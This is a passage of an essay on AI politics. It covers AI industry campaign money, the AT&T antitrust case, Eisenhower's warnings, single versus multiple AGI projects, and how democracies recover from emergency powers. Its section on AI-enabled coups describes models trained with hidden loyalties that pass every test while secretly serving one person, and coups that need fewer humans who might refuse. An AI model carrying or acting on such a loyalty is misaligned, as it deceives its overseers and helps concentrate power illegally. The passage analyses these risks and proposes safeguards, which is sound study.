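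Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Public First spent even more for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two groups linked to Leading the Future, to support the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate election. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

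These results count against the idea that AI companies can buy Congress. But a super PAC can influence a legislator without winning an election. Anyone thinking of writing an AI bill now knows that one author of such a law faced more than $8 million in hostile spending. The money spent on safe seats supported people who were almost certain to vote on the next bill and may remember who helped them.

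The public also can't trace all of the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules. Each network relies on people with a stake in a frontier company, so even the campaign for stricter rules had a sponsor that those rules would affect.

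### The telephone company and the Pentagon

In 1949 the United States depended on one company, AT&T, for its telephones and much of its military research. AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made over 90% of the equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had developed radar during the war and had just invented the transistor. The company was also about to start running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

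On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. It also wanted to make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents on reasonable terms.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department took AT&T's side. In early 1952 the department helped AT&T get the case frozen because of the Korean War. After Eisenhower became president, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the attorney general that breaking off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T offered its patents. Military officials also pressed Stanley Barnes, who ran the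 Justice Department's Antitrust Division, to drop the case, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*.

The settlement of 24 January 1956 kept AT&T intact but required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. Barnes thought confining AT&T to a regulated market was enough to protect customers. A House subcommittee disagreed in 1959 and called the settlement "devoid of merit".

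Watzinger and colleagues used the settlement to measure what happens when a dominant company has to share its technology. They compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents that Bell didn't own. Each comparison patent matched a Bell patent in year, technical field and number of citations before 1949. The researchers used only Bell patents from before the lawsuit, in case the suit had changed what the company chose to patent. This left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others.

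The two groups of patents received citations at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents received more from 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, and the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies.

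Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made, so competitors who could now use Bell's inventions had hardly anyone to sell to.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The settlement also wasn't the only reason that the transistor, Bell's most famous invention, spread. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, by Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, found that transistor technology began to spread much faster in 1952, when AT&T started licensing it and teaching other companies how to use it. The lawsuit was three years old by then and may have encouraged AT&T to share the technology.

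The government sued again in 1974. This time William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in the affected fields then rose by 19% compared with similar fields. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the number of its most important patents did not fall.

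So the Defense Department's fears for the country's leading laboratory look exaggerated, at least on innovation. Patents can't show whether the breakup made the telephone network less dependable in a war, which was a separate and reasonable worry.

The 1956 remedy would not work for AI in the same form. Bell's patents were already public, so licensing them let other companies use the inventions but revealed few secrets. Forcing OpenAI to publish its model weights would give them to Chinese companies too. The failure in telecommunications is more instructive, because an AI start-up with a better method still has to rent chips from companies that compete with it or have invested in its rivals. After 1984, local telephone companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. A similar rule could make cloud companies rent chips to outside developers on the same terms as their own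 laboratories and partners. This would not weaken the United States' position in its race with China, because the chips would stay where they are.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

Eisenhower, whose administration had settled the AT&T case, gave his farewell address on 17 January 1961. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he called the Soviet threat ruthless and "of indefinite duration" and said the country needed a permanent arms industry, but warned against the military-industrial complex gaining "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". A company can therefore gain too much influence without anyone planning it, simply because the government can't do without it.

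Eisenhower's second warning was about research. He feared that federal money would dominate the country's scholars, and that a government contract would become "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He also feared that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

Eisenhower's warning about an elite fits AI better than his warning about federal money. Arms makers in 1961 depended largely on government orders, and the Pentagon employed plenty of people who could evaluate a bomber. Frontier AI companies earn most of their money outside government and employ many of the people who understand the newest models. When these companies tell Congress what a model can do, or how far behind China is, Congress has few experts of its own who can check those claims.

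The rest of the address also applies to running a long contest. Eisenhower warned of a "recurring temptation" to believe that some spectacular and costly action would solve every difficulty, and asked for burdens that the country could carry steadily instead of the "emotional and transitory sacrifices of crisis". He wanted balance between national programmes, and between what the nation needs and what it demands of individuals. He called disarmament a "continuing imperative" and admitted he was disappointed by how little he had achieved. He relied on "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" for protection against the military-industrial complex, but secrecy makes it much harder to have such a citizenry.

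Eisenhower had presided over a great expansion of the nuclear arsenal, so he was describing a problem he had helped to create. He also offered no mechanism for addressing it, and even alert citizens may have no way to inspect a laboratory.

### How a few people could misuse AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a danger that Eisenhower didn't have to consider, which is that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The group might consist of a head of government, military officers or the leaders of an AI company. They identify three ways AI would make this easier.

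First, fewer people would need to cooperate. Amodei has this worry about governments, and Davidson and colleagues extend it to companies. A chief executive whose staff is mostly AI systems has fewer colleagues who could resign or alert the press.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone with enough access to a model's training might make it secretly favour one person but behave normally in every test. If the armed forces and civil service then adopted the model, the loyalty would spread with it, whereas a human conspiracy on this scale would probably leak.

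The last way is exclusive access. A developer usually has a stronger model internally than the one it sells. If AI speeds up AI research, this gap may grow, and a few people inside one organisation could have strategic advice, hacking ability and research capacity that nobody outside could match or even know about.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each, and most of them would fit into ordinary law and company rules. The last column below covers whether having several frontier companies would help.

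| Danger | Safeguards | Would several companies help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people need to cooperate | AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally; no single official in command of too many AI systems | Yes, if the government buys from more than one |
| Hidden loyalties | Outside audits of how a company trains its models; security against its own senior staff | Yes, since one company's models could help to check another's |
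| Exclusive access | Reports on what unreleased models can do; equally capable AI for legislatures, courts and other agencies | Yes, if the others are close behind |

It is uncertain whether current methods could reliably find a hidden loyalty in a model, and nobody has shown that a model can tell an illegal order from an unusual legal one. Sharing capable AI with courts and legislatures depends less on unsolved research, though it gives thieves more places to steal the AI from. Sharing it would help with ordinary oversight even if nobody attempts a coup.

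### One project or several

Aschenbrenner would merge the leading laboratories into one project under government command. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, found it very unclear whether merging would do more good than harm. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm, because it would concentrate power.

Security is the best reason to merge, because one project gives spies fewer targets than four. But a merged project might employ as many people as the four combined, and the government may be able to guard a few sites almost as well as one.

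A merger could either ease or intensify the race. It would end the competition between American companies, and pooling their chips might speed up American progress and widen the lead over China. China might then slow down because it saw less chance of catching up, or speed up out of alarm. The merged project could also progress more slowly than the separate companies would have, since large government programmes tend to be bureaucratic and several teams try more ideas than one.

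A simple calculation shows what the question of power depends on. Let p be the chance that someone who would misuse a project gains control of it. With k independent projects, the chance that this happens to at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance that it happens to all of them is pᵏ. If p is 5%, a value invented for illustration, and there are four projects, the first chance is about 19% and the second about one in 160,000. Several companies are therefore far safer if a plotter would need all of their AI, and more dangerous if one company's AI would be enough.

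That depends on how far apart the companies are. Three rivals a few weeks behind could probably help the government detect and resist an attempt, but they might be useless if they were two years behind. The projects are also not fully independent, because they rent from the same cloud companies and answer to the same president. For a single project, p would be different. Strict vetting might lower it, but if the project already belonged to the executive, one person would control both the best AI and the army.

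The number of companies also affects the risk of accidents. If four companies each decide whether a risky model is safe enough to build, there are four chances to get it wrong, whereas a single project could stop whenever its leaders had doubts. Competition has an advantage too, since one careful company can publish a safety method or evidence of danger that changes what the others do.

Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on safeguards that would help under either arrangement. This is sensible while it is so uncertain which arrangement is better. That uncertainty also favours keeping several companies for now, since a government can merge them later much more easily than it can split up a secret project.

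### Companies as a check on the state

Defenders of large private companies can reply that a strong company is a safeguard because it can refuse the government. Amodei accepts part of this, but in the June 2026 essay he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cites the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than other businesses do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

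Karpf objects that companies shouldn't design their own supervision, however sincere their leaders are. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that, the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. An evaluator paid a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

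Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei has asked for a regulator that could block Anthropic's models. But Congress hasn't created one, so for now evaluators have only the access companies choose to give them. A law could fix much of this by charging the companies a fee, letting a regulator choose and pay the evaluators, and making evaluators wait a few years before working for a company they had examined.

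A company's refusal can still be valuable, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, but it stops the government only if every other supplier also refuses. If four companies each had an even chance of refusing, and decided independently, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. A single dominant company could refuse far more effectively, but the government would have little power over it. Competition therefore protects the public better against the companies than against the state, and limits on surveillance have to come from laws that bind the government whichever company it buys from.

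Anthropic's refusal made a military policy public, and a judge could then examine it. An engineer who raised the same objection inside a secret national project might be prosecuted for telling anyone outside it.

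## Whether democracies recover from emergency measures

A country could more easily accept a secret project, or an emergency order against an AI company, if it could count on ending it afterwards. Democracies have often revoked emergency powers, sometimes within months and sometimes only after decades, but the earlier formula treats any loss of accountability as permanent.

### The garrison state that never came

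In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a future in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence", replaced business people as the most powerful group in society. They would abolish legislatures, suppress rival parties and hold plebiscites instead of elections. They might still call their state a democracy. Lasswell distinguished real democracy, in which many people share power, from "mystic" democracy, in which a few rulers speak in the name of the people. He thought the garrison state was likely enough to deserve study, but not inevitable.

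Four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union tested this idea, and the United States never became a garrison state. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), political scientist Aaron Friedberg explains why by looking at taxation, conscription, industrial planning, scientific research and arms manufacturing. The government grew in the early Cold War, but distrust of central power, along with self-interest, kept it from growing further. For example, Congress never adopted the universal military training that Truman wanted. Military spending fell from about 14% of the economy in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s, and the draft ended in 1973.

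Friedberg also thinks these limits helped win the Cold War, because they protected the economy, technological progress and public support for a long contest. As Domin (2002) puts it in a review, the United States outlived the Soviet empire "precisely because" its government did not infringe on its citizens' freedoms. If that is right, measures that weaken democratic checks may also do less for a democracy's lead in AI than their supporters expect.

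A single rivalry can't prove this, since the Soviet economy had many other weaknesses. Friedberg's examples are also mostly burdens that people noticed. Taxpayers and the parents of conscripts knew what the government was taking and could complain to Congress, but people whose letters the CIA secretly opened couldn't complain because they didn't know it was happening.

Rivalry sometimes even improved American democracy. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak describes how Soviet propaganda about American racism embarrassed officials who were competing for support in Asia and Africa. In a December 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools, the Justice Department asked the judges to consider racial discrimination in the context of "the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". When the Court ruled against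 school segregation in May 1954, the government's radio station, Voice of America, quickly broadcast the news in 34 languages.

Civil rights lawyers had fought segregation for decades, so the Cold War deserves only part of the credit for ending it. The Cold War also gave officials a reason to silence some critics. In 1950 the State Department cancelled the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism to foreign audiences, and he didn't get it back until 1958. Rivalry helped reformers when foreigners could see the injustice and the government cared what they thought. A contest over chips and secret research gives a government less reason to care what foreigners think.

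### Powers that outlast the crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs is much less hopeful. In *Government Growth*, he describes a "ratchet effect", in which governments expand during wars and depressions, then shrink, but not to their old size. Laws, court rulings and changed opinions keep part of the expansion in place. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Econlib gives American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 as a later case.

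The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), objects that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs's figures partly support both Higgs and Cowen. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7% to 26.2% of GDP in Britain, but only from 10.4% to 10.9% in neutral Sweden. By 1996, government spending had reached 64.1% of GDP in Sweden, compared with 43% in Britain.

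Sweden has a large government and is one of the world's most highly rated democracies, so a large government can be accountable. Higgs separates a government's size from its power to coerce people, and that power matters more to whether democracies recover from emergency measures. The history of particular emergency powers is therefore better evidence than total spending.

In 1973 a special Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias reported that the United States had been in a declared national emergency since March 1933, which was longer than most Americans had been alive. Four declarations were still in force: Roosevelt's on the banking crisis, Truman's on Korea, and Nixon's two, on a postal strike and the balance of payments. They let the president use about 470 special legal provisions, including powers to seize property and restrict travel.

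Congress took these powers back. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended them after two years, and it let Congress stop any new emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions in this way, and in 1985 Congress rewrote the Act to allow a veto. As The Fulcrum notes, many emergencies now continue long after the crises that justified them. President Carter's emergency over the hostages in Iran, declared in November 1979, was still in force 46 years later. Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override the veto.

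The number of emergencies makes the harm look greater than it is, because most of them mainly allow sanctions on foreigners. Congress and the courts also sometimes end or limit emergency measures. In 2023 President Biden signed a congressional resolution that ended the Covid emergency, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. But *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Sweden's V-Dem Institute, notes that he then imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

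Church also led a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee found that the NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. The CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters and built an index of about 1.5 million names. The FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and sent Martin Luther King a secret recording with a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. It had also once kept a list of 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

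| Power or programme | Years | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four national emergencies | 1933–1978 | 45 years | An act of Congress |
| NSA copying of telegrams | 1945–1975 | 30 years | The defence secretary, during the Senate investigation |
| CIA mail opening | 1953–1973 | 20 years | The chief postal inspector threatened to stop helping |
| FBI disruption of political groups | 1956–1971 | 15 years | Burglars stole FBI files and sent them to the press |
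| NSA bulk collection of phone records | 2001–2015 | 14 years | A leak, then an act of Congress |

All of these powers ended, but recovery took at least 14 years each time. The investigations of the 1970s led to permanent intelligence committees and a court that approves national security wiretaps. The table omits any undiscovered programmes, and it omits powers that ended quickly. Wartime press censorship and most rationing, for example, stopped within months of Japan's surrender in 1945. People had felt those restrictions every day, whereas few noticed the old emergency declarations and almost nobody knew about the surveillance.

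### What a slow recovery costs

The earlier formula can take the speed of recovery into account. Suppose that a country has a chance g each year of regaining the accountability it gave up. Over T years, it can expect to go without that accountability for this share of the time:

(1 − (1 − g)ᵀ) / (gT).

The new limit on b is the old limit divided by this share. For a country that will probably lead anyway, the old limit was 0.0875. The table assumes a period of 20 years, and its chances of recovery are invented.

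| Yearly chance of recovery | Share of 20 years lost | New limit on b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.875 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.136 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.096 |

If the country has a 50% chance of recovering each year, recovery takes two years on average, and the country could give up nearly all its accountability and still come out ahead. This is the best mathematical case for a short emergency like the one Aschenbrenner has in mind. If the chance is 5%, recovery takes about 20 years on average, as it did for the CIA's mail programme, and the limit on how much accountability the country could give up rises much less.

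However, this calculation assumes that the chance of recovery doesn't depend on how much the country gives up. Courts and voters can take away one extra power that a president has gained, but not if the president has suspended the courts and elections, so the chance of recovery might then be close to zero. A quick recovery is therefore least likely after the most extreme measures, whose justification depends most on it.

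### Emergencies in 60 democracies

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using two sources on states of emergency and V-Dem's data, which come from thousands of experts who rate countries' institutions. Their paper *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. In the second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure was 75%.

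*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) is the researchers' own account of their study, which allowed for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. The data contained 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. When a decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of cases.

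A 75% increase can still leave the risk fairly low. If a democracy's ordinary risk of starting to decline were 2% a year, a figure chosen for illustration, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%. Over five years, the total risk would rise from about 10% to 16%, so most democracies would not start to decline.

It is also unclear how much of this increase the emergencies cause. A country with riots or an ambitious president may be more likely both to declare an emergency and to become less democratic. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan's government had been tightening its control over the courts and the press for years before a failed coup in 2016. It used the emergency that followed to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss over 140,000 from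 their jobs.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* comes closer to showing whether emergency powers cause democratic decline or are a symptom of it. In established democracies between 1973 and 2018, Peltz found no link between decline and emergencies over natural disasters, but did find one for emergencies over domestic man-made events. Since politicians can't cause natural disasters, this suggests that emergency powers alone do little harm in an established democracy and that the politics around them matters more. Disaster emergencies may also be shorter, which would make them safer regardless of the politics. An emergency over the AI race fits neither group, because the danger is man-made but mostly foreign.

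Peltz also found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency rules. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports preliminary evidence that different kinds of emergency rules have different consequences. These findings support proposals such as Ackerman's, in which each renewal needs more votes than the last.

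Formal emergencies may not be the main danger, though. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism threatens democracy less through emergency powers than through a growing security apparatus and populist politics. If the same is true of the AI race, putting an end date on an emergency order would leave the greater danger in place.

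The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had each been democracies for at least 15 years before their democracies declined. Hungary has been under successive states of emergency since 2015, over migration, Covid and the war in Ukraine, and its government often used them for unrelated purposes. Leaders in the five countries also relied on ordinary laws that worked like emergency powers, and on talk of urgent danger. Leaders could talk about the AI race in the same way without declaring an emergency. Because the study covers only countries where democracy declined, it can't show how often emergencies lead to decline, and it notes that many democracies survive them.

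Declining democracies often recover too. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. In Brazil and Poland, voters replaced the governments responsible for the declines. However, Poland is still less democratic than it was in 2015, much as Higgs would expect, and Zambia recovered but is declining again.

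This 70% and Lührmann and Rooney's 86% can both be true, because a democracy can collapse and later recover. The 86% also covers only declines that coincided with an emergency. Emergencies may accompany the declines that are hardest to reverse, but researchers would have to compare recovery in the same set of countries to find out.

### How democratic the leader is

The argument for a democratic lead depends on the leading country staying democratic, which is now in dispute. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 2025 drop moved it from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years.

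The score for Congress's checks on the president fell the most in 2025, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. The score for judicial checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This matches the Anthropic dispute of 2026, in which a judge acted within weeks while the committees in Congress asked for little.

Other assessments also found a decline in American democracy. The Century Foundation, an American think tank that Nord and colleagues quote, argued that it "is already collapsing". Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists, recorded a fall in its rating from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025. Re: Russia's account of Freedom House's review of 2025 discusses an American decline in a year when rights deteriorated in 54 countries and improved in 35.

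These ratings depend heavily on experts' opinions. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline in democracy, and that experts might simply have become more pessimistic. Many academics also dislike Trump and may judge him harshly. Using several experts for each country reduces the effect of individual errors but can't remove a bias that most of them share.

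Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators were also critical. In a commentary printed in the 2026 report, they objected to "inflated language" and said the report overstated the global decline. But they stood behind the data and called the American fall "the big story", so their criticism hardly affects that finding.

Some of the evidence is less open to bias. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He also fired the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. But American elections still appear competitive. Nord and colleagues rated the 2024 election as free and fair, and in November 2025 the president's party lost the governors' races in Virginia and New Jersey.

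A score of 0.57 isn't a probability, so it can't replace s, the chance in the earlier formula that a leading democracy stays accountable. But if the decline has lowered s from, say, 0.9 to 0.7, the limit on b for a country that will probably lead falls from 0.0875 to 0.0625, because its victory would do less for freedom. V-Dem puts China among the world's lowest-rated countries, so an American lead still looks much better than a Chinese one, though it justifies a smaller sacrifice than it did in 2023.

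### Fewer people who can refuse

Governments have often failed to keep emergency powers because they needed the cooperation of people who refused to give it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes his failure to large crowds, parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces. Yoon lost office, and Nord and colleagues now list South Korea as close to a democratic recovery, a year after they listed it as in decline.

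Lasswell expected even a garrison state to depend on its workers, because they could easily "throw sand in the gears" of a modern assembly line. Its rulers would therefore have to maintain morale and reduce large differences in income. But Lasswell thought they would treat unskilled workers more harshly, since machines had made their labour less valuable in industry and in war. Advanced AI could also make skilled workers' labour less valuable, including that of the analysts and officers who might otherwise refuse an illegal order.

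Suppose an illegal plan needs ten officers, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten will obey about 35% of the time. If AI cuts the number to three, all three will obey about 73% of the time. Real officers influence one another, so one refusal might lead to many more, or fear might make everyone obey. Even so, when a plan needs fewer people, there are fewer who could be the first to refuse.

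With AI, surveillance too would need fewer people. The CIA opened only about 34 letters a day over 20 years, partly because people had to open and read them by hand. An AI programme wouldn't have that limit, and if it didn't need the post office, a postal inspector couldn't end it.

Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in the Nepali Times that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones. He thinks open-source models could help prevent this by keeping AI from concentrating power in a few hands. He also notes that the printing press and railways disrupted politics before new institutions restored a balance. His argument is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it.

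AI could help a democracy recover, too. The Church Committee took more than a year to investigate the intelligence agencies, and a legislature with capable AI might search the same files in days. Automated systems can also record everything they do. But investigators would need access to the records, and the executive could delete them first. In 1973, CIA director Richard Helms ordered staff to destroy the files on the agency's secret drug experiments.

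### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Researchers could learn more by tracking individual emergency powers than by comparing national scores. They could record when each power began, whether the public knew about it, whether it had an end date and when the government gave it up. If powers with end dates ended much sooner than similar powers without them, legislatures would have good reason to rely on such dates. Researchers would also have to check whether a power that had officially ended continued under another law. France ended a two-year state of emergency in 2017, but only after writing several of its powers into ordinary law.

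V-Dem's ratings for 2026, due in 2027, will be the first since 2024 to reassess American elections. A rise in the score for Congress's checks would be an early sign of recovery. If most recoveries come around the end of the first electoral cycle, as Nord and colleagues found, the more important test will be whether the next president gives up the powers Trump has gained. Keeping them would be strong evidence for Higgs's ratchet, especially if the new president came from the other party.

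Evidence on AI's effect would have to come from inside governments. Congress could require agencies to report each year how many people must approve a surveillance operation or a drone strike, and how many could stop one. If those numbers fell sharply, past recoveries would be a poor guide, because they happened when governments needed far more people to carry out their orders.
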